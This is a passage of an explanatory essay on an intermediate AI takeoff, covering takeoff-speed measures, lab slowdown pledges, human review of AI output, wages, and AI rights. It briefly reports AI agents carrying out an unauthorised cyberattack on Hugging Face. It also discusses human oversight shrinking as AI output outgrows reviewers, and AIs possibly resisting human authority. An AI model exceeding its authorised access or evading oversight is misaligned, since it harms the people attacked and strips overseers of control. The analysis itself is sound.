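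The third stage is the spread of AI through the rest of the economy, at a speed that depends mostly on how quickly organisations can change. A bank, for example, may need its regulator's permission to let AI approve loans. Regulators and managers can slow the spread, as can employees who know how the work is really done. People would notice new firms with hardly any employees and fewer vacancies for junior office staff. Output statistics might show little at first, because firms spend time and money on reorganising before they gain anything from it.

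Physical production catches up last. In early 2025, Forethought compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. AI could direct human workers until robots improved. The first useful robots would probably be shaped like people, because most equipment is designed for human bodies. People would have to help build them, so this stage would start gradually. The scarce inputs would be land, energy, minerals and factories, and their owners would hold the advantage, along with whoever issues building permits. This stage would look like a building boom, with electricity use and the number of robots doubling every few years.

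Robots could become much cheaper as factories build more of them. Forethought points out that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell by about 27 percent each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, a $100,000 robot would cost about $4,000 once factories had built a thousand times as many robots.

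These stages would overlap, and their order could change. AI of average ability might be good enough for most office jobs before it could do a researcher's job, in which case the third stage would begin before the second. The income from office work would then pay for the chips that the second stage needs.

### How fast is "intermediate"?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as quoted by AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. The four stages above would be a moderate takeoff if they took years, or a slow one if factories and power stations took decades to catch up.

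The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in the history of the world economy. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

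A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world that only just passes Christiano's test. AI can replace people at everything, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table fixes human output at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
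| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in year 5. This counts as a slow takeoff, although the world goes from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling within five years.

If AI's output rose tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown very little over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast. The 25-fold yearly growth in AI workers that Forethought estimates would also give a fast takeoff if AI's output rose in proportion. Bottlenecks in the rest of the economy would make output rise much more slowly, which makes a slow takeoff more likely.

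Christiano's test measures economic output rather than AI's abilities. Suppose AI improves steadily for ten years, but firms take so long to adopt it that superintelligence arrives before output has doubled. The takeoff would then count as fast, even though AI's abilities never jumped. A takeoff passes the test only if AI that is powerful but not superintelligent is in wide use for long enough to double the economy.

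Another measure does not depend on how quickly firms adopt AI. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily do all of them. By this measure, an intermediate takeoff is one that takes years.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In their version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet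 ultimatum.

They estimate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold in ten years, or nearly double every year. Research effort grows faster than this even in their conservative scenario, where the growth could come mostly from extra copies of the AI, so the forecast could apply to an intermediate takeoff.

The main objection is that research also needs laboratories, experiments and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't limit the rest. In experimental fields, AI could still reanalyse old data, run simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing a few very good experiments. Averaging is a reasonable way to count discoveries, but a century of progress in mathematics would do little for patients who need new drugs.

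If technology advanced ten times as fast, people still couldn't think or talk to one another much faster, and many institutions would still have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would be the same but shorter. They compare the uneven speedup to a century of normal technological progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped deliberate over the US response to the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

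Vaccine approval is an example of a decision that may be hard to speed up. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Forethought suggests this may have been because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

Suppose designing a new vaccine takes 60 days, testing it on people takes 200 and analysing the results takes 20. The agency's staff then read the application for 15 days, and the notice period takes another 15, for a total of 310 days. AI that designs, analyses and reads a hundred times as fast cuts 95 of these days to about one. The trial and the notice period still take 215 days, so the whole process is only about 1.4 times as fast. If better methods also shortened the trial to 20 days, the notice period would be more than 40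 percent of the remaining time.

The notice period gives outside experts time to study the evidence and decide whether to object. The government could abolish it, and an AI could read all the documents in minutes, but the experts would still need days. If they relied on an AI's summary instead, the decision would depend on how much they trusted the AI.

At ten times the present pace, technology would advance by five months' worth during that 15-day wait and by forty years' worth during a president's four-year term. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI near human level could make this slowness a bigger problem in one respect, because it would speed up technology without being wise enough for people to trust it with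 the decisions.

The best-known scenario of a faster takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It also begins with AI assisting research, followed by very large numbers of AIs doing the research themselves. But a company automates its programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence by about the end of that year, before AI of human ability has had time to change most of the economy. Robots and factories multiply later, with superintelligent AI directing their design. In an intermediate takeoff, AI would still have about human ability at that stage, and people would still be negotiating with it over building permits.

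### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or companies could also make a takeoff intermediate by limiting how capable AI becomes. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They asked for this ability rather than an immediate slowdown because companies and countries under competitive pressure have no good way to slow down together.

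On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he proposed three steps:

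- independent evaluators working inside each company
- common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries
- cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not stop work. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as saying that "pacing" does not mean "stopping". He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models.

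On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for American legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Under Amodei's proposals, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. UA.News adds that he wants the law to restrain "full" self-improvement, in which AI creates a more powerful successor without people.

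Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Each generation in the feedback loop would therefore take at least 14 days. With a new model every six months, the wait would lengthen each generation by about 8 percent at most. But if AI ever became able to produce a successor every day, the wait would cut the number of generations from 365 a year to about 24. The rule therefore slows Anthropic little now and would matter most in a runaway. It doesn't limit how much each generation can improve the model or what other companies do.

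Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Even an AI that perfectly shared its developers' aims might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety measures and human capabilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

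OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Developers can measure perplexity easily and precisely, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing available to an IQ score for models.

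Perplexity has some of the same problems as IQ. A model's score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. Training by trial and error can also make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity doesn't show where human level is, because even a mediocre language model may predict the next word better than a person who understands the subject. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as accepting that any such standards would require "some degree of judgment".

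Neither company proposes holding AI at average human ability. OpenAI's limits are for systems more intelligent than people, and Amodei's proposals concern the pace of improvement. If a government did cap ability near the human level, laboratories would have good reason to put all their effort into making AI of that level cheaper. They could then run far more copies, and both the labour explosion and the economic loop could continue under the cap. To slow those too, the government would have to limit chips or the use of AI in efficiency research.

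### Rivals and enforcement

The most common objection to a slowdown is that rivals would not join in. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

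ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. They do this partly by training on the output of American models and copying methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If American laboratories held back each new model for six months, Chinese laboratories would have nothing newer to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

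Restricting American companies' chips, or their use of AI in research, would shrink their lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably not eliminate it. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, halving a laboratory's effective computing power would reduce its model's ability by less than a third of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, because each further gain in ability takes a multiple of the previous computing power.

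These estimates are uncertain, and they apply to a rival that is still behind. Once Chinese laboratories had caught up with everything American companies had published or released, they would have no more American work to learn from, but they would no longer be behind. A six-month delay is therefore much safer for the American lead than a ten-year cap, for which the United States would almost certainly need an agreement with China.

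Such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they can't tell from outside whether it is serving customers or training a better model. Enforcement also gets harder every year, because efficiency improvements reduce the number of chips needed to reach a banned level of ability. If the necessary computing power fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years. The limit on chips would have to keep tightening, and would eventually affect ordinary businesses and universities.

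Other critics think the companies' plans are too weak. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and that its standards are still "woefully inadequate". On this view, a six-week delay only pauses the race.

As of early December 2026, the most concrete commitments were about supervision. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met White House officials to discuss an accord they had signed earlier. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones CNA lists limits how capable a model may be.

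### How to tell which takeoff is happening

An intermediate takeoff would look different from both ordinary growth and a rapid jump, though not all of the differences would appear early.

| What to watch | Ordinary growth | Intermediate takeoff | Rapid jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the best AI | Still needs people for most long projects | Does most jobs, but stays near human level for years | Passes the best people at nearly everything within months |
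| Number of AI workers | Grows, but mostly as assistants | Grows many times over at about the same ability | Matters less, because better AI soon replaces them |
| World output | Grows a few percent a year | Doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Changes little, then doubles within a year |
| Office jobs | Change gradually | Change greatly over several years, before most physical jobs do | May change little before superintelligence arrives |
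| Factories and power stations | Multiply at the usual pace | Multiply faster after AI has spread through offices | Multiply after superintelligence, to its designs |

Ordinary growth is the easier of the two to rule out. If world output grew 9 percent a year for several years, it would be on course to double in eight years, which would be unprecedented. An earlier sign would be firms outside the AI industry giving AI whole jobs that last for months, without anyone checking each step. In late 2026, people still set priorities and reviewed much of the work even at AI laboratories.

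A rapid jump would be much harder to distinguish from an intermediate takeoff in advance, because both start with AI doing more and more AI research. The best clue would be whether AI was catching up with humans at slow work, such as choosing a research programme or learning a job over several months, as quickly as it had at puzzles and programming. If it was, AI would probably not stay near human level for long. Laboratories would see this first, and might be using a much better model internally months before releasing it. Outsiders would then depend on evaluators inside the companies and on figures such as the perplexity results that OpenAI has decided to publish.

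## How people and AI could share research and work

If AI stayed near human level for years, people would work alongside it during that time. At AI laboratories, people still choose the research questions and check the work. How long they keep doing so will depend partly on whether they improve the research or only slow it down.

### When a person is worth the wait

A person and an AI do better together than the AI alone only if the person adds something the AI lacks and that contribution is worth more than the delay of involving her. She might notice mistakes that the AI misses, or know what a customer wants. She doesn't have to be better than the AI overall, because making different mistakes from the AI can matter more than being more capable.

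In a simple case, an AI finishes a task in *a* hours and succeeds with probability *p*. A person then spends *h* hours reviewing and correcting the result, which raises the probability of success to *q*. If the AI waits for her before it starts the next task, her review increases the number of successes per hour only if

*q*/*p* > 1 + *h*/*a*.

Say the AI takes 10 hours to do a task and succeeds half the time, and an hour of human review, during which the AI waits, raises this to 80 percent. The review multiplies the success rate by 1.6 and the time per task by 1.1, so the company gets more successes per hour with it. If a faster AI does the same task in one hour, the review improves the success rate as much as before but doubles the time, so the company gets more successes by skipping it.

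The answer can change if failures do damage. If each failure destroys half as much value as a success creates, the fast AI produces a net value of 0.25 successes an hour alone and 0.35 with review. It therefore makes sense to keep people involved longest where mistakes are harmful or hard to undo.

### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) predicted that people and computers would work together so closely that they could think as no human brain ever had. He based this partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly,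 he could have done between six and seven times as much actual thinking, though his record covered only one person.

Licklider wanted people to set goals, propose hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. People would also handle situations too unlikely for anyone to have programmed for. He didn't expect this arrangement to last, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

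Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried to automate completely, where people helped the machine by doing only the jobs that had proved too hard to automate. A programmer who spends her day approving changes that AI wrote may be closer to that role than to the partnership he hoped for. Licklider also thought that many people should share a large computer because it was too fast and expensive to serve just one, but now one person often divides her time among many AI agents.

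The engineer Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a research programme for making people better at solving complex problems. Engelbart treated a trained person and her tools, language and methods as a single system to improve. In one example, an architect designs a building on a screen, and his computer "clerk" calculates that a window will reflect sunlight onto the road on midsummer mornings.

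Engelbart doubted that intelligence was the limiting factor in a person's effectiveness. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to make further gains, starting with tools for computer programmers. This feedback loop doesn't require people or machines to become more intelligent. Like the loop in chip-design tools, it has run for decades without runaway growth, perhaps because people still had to do the slowest parts of the work. AI of average ability could take over some of those parts.

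### Chess teams

In chess, human-computer teams gained an advantage over computers alone and then lost it. In 1998, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov explained in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

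In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at getting their programs to examine the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that weak players who worked well with their machines could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who used their machines less well.

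At that time, the best programs were about as good as the best people. By 2020, the best program was rated nearly 700 points higher than any person has ever been. A person who overrules such a program at normal playing speed nearly always picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, which leaves little room for a person to add anything. The advantage seems to have lasted for some years after programs surpassed people, though it is hard to say exactly when it disappeared.

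Teams that use AI of average ability might benefit from non-experts who are good at directing it. Partnerships between people and AI might last longer in research than they did in chess, because people have to decide what is worth finding out, whereas the rules of chess already define what counts as winning.

### Knowing when to trust AI

In experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by analysing 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023.

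Combinations of people and AI tended to do best when the person alone was better than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when to overrule the AI, so they are less likely than people who are bad at it to overrule the AI when it is right.

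In most of these experiments, an older AI gave a suggestion to a person, who then made the decision. The results are weaker evidence about projects in which people and AI do different parts of the work. Combinations of people and AI did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or a picture, but few of the experiments included such tasks.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers expected AI to make them more than 20 percent faster. It made them 19 percent slower, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them time. AI has improved so much since then that the 19 percent figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much it helps. That matters because people decide how carefully to check AI's work based on how good they think it is.

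Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, examine this with a mathematical model. A person spends a fixed time *t*₀ setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the person spends time *t* reviewing and correcting the result. If the AI fails with probability *f*, the number of successful projects per unit of time is

(1 − *f* × *e*^(−*t*)) / (*t* + *t*₀).

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. One unit of review time has about a 63 percent chance of correcting a wrong result. Reviewing is worthwhile only while the AI's probability of failure, *f*, is above 1/(1 + *t*₀), where *t*₀ is the setup time. If setup takes one unit, people should stop reviewing once the AI succeeds at least half the time. If setup takes 9 units, they should continue until it succeeds 90 percent of the time, because a failure then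 wastes much more of their work.

The table applies the formula to an AI that succeeds 20 percent of the time, with a setup time of one unit. In each row, the person chooses the amount of review that would be best if her belief were true.

| What the person believes | Successful projects per 100 units of time |
|---|---|
| (She works without AI) | 32 |
| The AI succeeds 20 percent of the time | 36 |
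| The AI never succeeds | 35 |
| The AI succeeds half the time | 20 |

Trusting the AI too little barely hurts her here, but trusting it too much leaves her far worse off than not using it at all. Better AI can reduce output, which is the paradox in the title. If the AI succeeded 10 percent of the time and she overestimated it in the same proportion, as the model measures this, she would still review its work and complete about 32 projects. When the AI's success rate rises to 20 percent, she stops reviewing and completes 20 projects.

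The model uses no data, and it assumes that a person can correct any mistake given enough time. That assumption guarantees she has something to add, which isn't true of a weak chess player using a modern program. But Qi and Wang also point out a problem that companies could fix: some employers judge staff by how much they use AI, which rewards the overconfidence that does the damage.

### More code than people can review

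Even people who trust AI the right amount can run out of time to check its work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

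Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, researchers He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12 percent, and most of the gain came as developers used it more.

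Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave average increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The company also had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies would probably gain less.

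The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The number of pull requests with a written human review therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer was doing roughly as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the additional pull requests received either an approval without comment or only an AI review.

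Lighter review caused the company no obvious problems, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Much of the earlier reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the damage may not have appeared yet. The share of undone changes also misses service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A company that sells customer-support software can perhaps accept this risk. An AI laboratory takes a larger risk if it reviews its training code this lightly, because an unnoticed mistake could affect every later model.

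Open-source projects also accept a lot of AI-assisted work without much checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. When people review AI's code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

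Writing more code also doesn't mean finishing more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

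Developers who used all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions of a program. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had generally risen across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps had not.

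Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. In their model, the pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, so neither can easily replace the other. If both have equal weight at a single stage, doubling AI output alone raises final output by 21 percent, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26 percent.

This estimate assumes that human effort is the obstacle. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing, and more reviewers would not change that. The developers also weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Still, the two studies are fairly consistent. A company can avoid the limit on human review by reviewing less, but people still have to decide what to build and persuade others to use it.

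### Improving AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at FAIR, a research laboratory at Meta, argue that people should deliberately stay involved in AI research. They want people and AI to improve AI together, which they call co-improvement, instead of having an AI improve itself.

Developers would first create tests of how well AI collaborates on research, then create training data and methods that raise its scores, as they have done for programming. People and AI would work together at every stage, choosing a problem, agreeing on how to measure progress, proposing methods, planning and running experiments, and analysing the errors before choosing the next problem. They would use the same process to develop safety methods and the values that AI should follow.

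Weston and Foerster argue that shared research is safer because people who take part in every round have more chances to correct its direction. An AI working alone might pursue a badly specified goal that leaves out what people need. AI could also help find and fix its own flaws. For example, they think people can trick models into breaking their rules because the models don't recognize the trick, so more capable models might be harder to trick.

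The argument depends on people understanding the research they take part in. A person who approves most of what AI proposes without comment is formally involved in every round but corrects very little. Weston and Foerster intend much closer collaboration, but the software company's reviewers also once commented on a larger share of the work.

One objection is that a laboratory that waits for people to understand each result may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

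Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster than autonomous self-improvement, because AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself fully. If they are right, competition favours keeping people involved, though they don't address this directly. They offer no experiment comparing the two approaches, but the agents whose papers reviewers rejected would probably have done better with a good supervisor.

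But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. As AI gets faster and makes fewer mistakes, people contribute less and waiting for them slows the work more. Co-improvement would then no longer be the faster method, and laboratories would keep people involved only if the law, an agreement with rivals or their own rules required it. Weston and Foerster want people always to be a necessary part of decisions, but their argument about speed can't guarantee that.

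### How long people would still be useful

The partnership could last as long as AI stayed at average ability, because experts would still have knowledge and taste that it lacked. But the number of experts would limit how much of the AI's work they could check. If the amount of AI work grew fivefold a year, as in Forethought's conservative scenario, and the number of reviewers stayed the same, reviewers who could check everything at first could check less than 1 percent of it after three years.

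Checking a small sample of work would in one respect be more useful with AI than with human workers, because copies of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a mistake affects one piece of work in a hundred, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten examples, and reviewers could then have the developers correct every copy at once. But the sample would probably miss a disastrous mistake that happens only once in a million tasks, so people would also need to check the most dangerous work separately.

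An ordinary adult could help AI of average human ability by doing tasks that AI was still unusually bad at, such as following moving objects on a screen. She would also know things about her workplace and customers that nobody had written down. These advantages might last for years in some jobs and weeks in others, depending on how quickly developers collected the missing data.

If AI surpassed experts, the partnership would probably end at different times for different kinds of work. In Qi and Wang's model, with a setup time of 9 units, review stops being worthwhile when the AI's failure rate falls below 10 percent. An AI that started with a failure rate of 50 percent and halved it every year would reach that rate in a little over two years. If each failure also did nine times as much harm as a success did good, review would remain worthwhile until the rate fell to 1 percent, which would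 take about five and a half years.

In practice, people might stop being useful before then. A reviewer who finds one mistake in every hundred results will struggle to pay attention to the other 99. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 study in which Bastani and Cachon found that it can become harder to give people an incentive to stay vigilant as AI gets more reliable.

People could still decide what the research was for. Licklider expected them to set the goals "at least in the early years", and being better at every research task would not give an AI the right to choose which diseases to study first. But setting goals takes much less time than doing research, so most of today's researchers would not be needed. The rest would have a role because they had the authority to decide, whether or not they made better decisions than the AI.

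## Trade, law and conflict between people and many human-level AIs

People can keep the authority to set goals only while AIs accept it or are too weak to resist. If AIs were about as able as people, both sides might do better by trading than by fighting. That depends first on whether people would have anything worth selling.

### What an hour of human work would be worth

Suppose an AI can write either 10 analyses or 5 reports in an hour, and a person can write one of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two analyses for each report it writes, while a person gives up only one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in reports.

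Say an AI can write 5 reports or 10 analyses an hour, and a person can write 1 of either. A company has 10 hours of AI time and 5 hours of human time, and needs 10 reports and as many analyses as possible. If the people write analyses, the AI spends 2 hours on the reports and 8 on analyses, and the company gets 85 analyses. If the people write 5 of the reports instead, the AI spends 1 hour on reports and 9 on analyses, and the company gets 90. So there is useful work for people even though the AI is faster at both tasks.

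The work may still pay poorly. The AI can write a report for $0.40, so nobody will pay a person more than that for the same report. She writes one an hour, so she can earn at most $0.40 an hour. If people wrote all the reports anyone wanted, competition could push her pay down to $0.20, the price of the analysis she could write instead.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows that this cap applies very generally once AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. People couldn't keep report-writing to themselves, for example, because they couldn't write enough reports for an economy with ever more AIs. AIs would have to write reports too, and the price would settle at what a report costs them to produce. Similarly, when a small country trades two goods with a country large enough to make both, the large country sets their relative price.

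Firms might never automate some jobs, such as hospitality and live performance, because the economy can keep growing without more of them. In Restrepo's model, the cap on wages also applies to these jobs, because firms leave them to people only as long as people cost less than the computing power that would replace them.

The cap rises with the price of renting AI. If demand raised the rent for an hour of AI to $100, a report would cost $20, and a person who writes one report an hour could earn up to $20 an hour. If software then became twice as efficient and the price of computing power stayed the same, the cap would halve. The labour explosion would therefore tend to push office wages down even if no AI became more intelligent. Plumbers would not face this competition until robots could do plumbing.

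### Wages and who owns the chips

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model how wages change as machines take over harder tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs. In the model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. They define AGI as AI that can do every task people can.

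| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of tasks in each period, but never all of them | Rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | The same, but sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but not a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover |

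In the AGI scenarios, especially the aggressive one, output grows about ten times as fast as in business as usual. Wages can collapse even before machines can do everything, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until labour is no longer scarce. Investment can make labour scarce again by making machines and buildings plentiful enough, which is why wages recover in the last scenario.

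That scenario is the closest to AI of average ability, but wages might not recover, because most displaced workers couldn't do the tasks that such AI leaves to people. When workers differ in skill in Korinek and Suh's model, an ever smaller group of superstars earns ever higher wages while most people's labour loses much of its value. Wages would keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

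Near-term forecasts are milder. In every scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages for office and other mental work grow more slowly than they would without AI, while other wages grow faster. The scenarios include an extreme one in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

Restrepo is more optimistic, and calculates that average wages in the long run would be higher than in an economy without AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Wages could still collapse after rising far above their old level, as long as they fell only part of the way back. Restrepo's argument assumes that computing power and labour are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Scarce natural resources also worsen the outlook for wages in Korinek and Suh's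 model.

Even if wages held up, they would become a tiny part of total income. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains therefore have far more computing capacity than the computers do. If computers reached 10^30 operations a second and replicating everyone's work took 10^27, labour would earn at most 0.1 percent of all income. Almost all the rest would go to the owners of the computing power.

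In the report-writing example, someone working eight hours a day would earn at most $3.20 a day. Someone who owned enough chips to run ten of the AIs around the clock would take in $480 a day. If she spent nine-tenths of that on electricity and replacing worn-out chips, she would still have $48. Restrepo suggests either redistributing such income to everyone or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. Companies own most of the chips today. If AIs could own property, they might eventually own chips too.

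### A game with two losers

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their main reason is human safety. Their argument is about AIs of roughly human ability that can take people's plans into account when making their own, and whose goals partly conflict with ours. People could simply control much weaker AIs, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from us.

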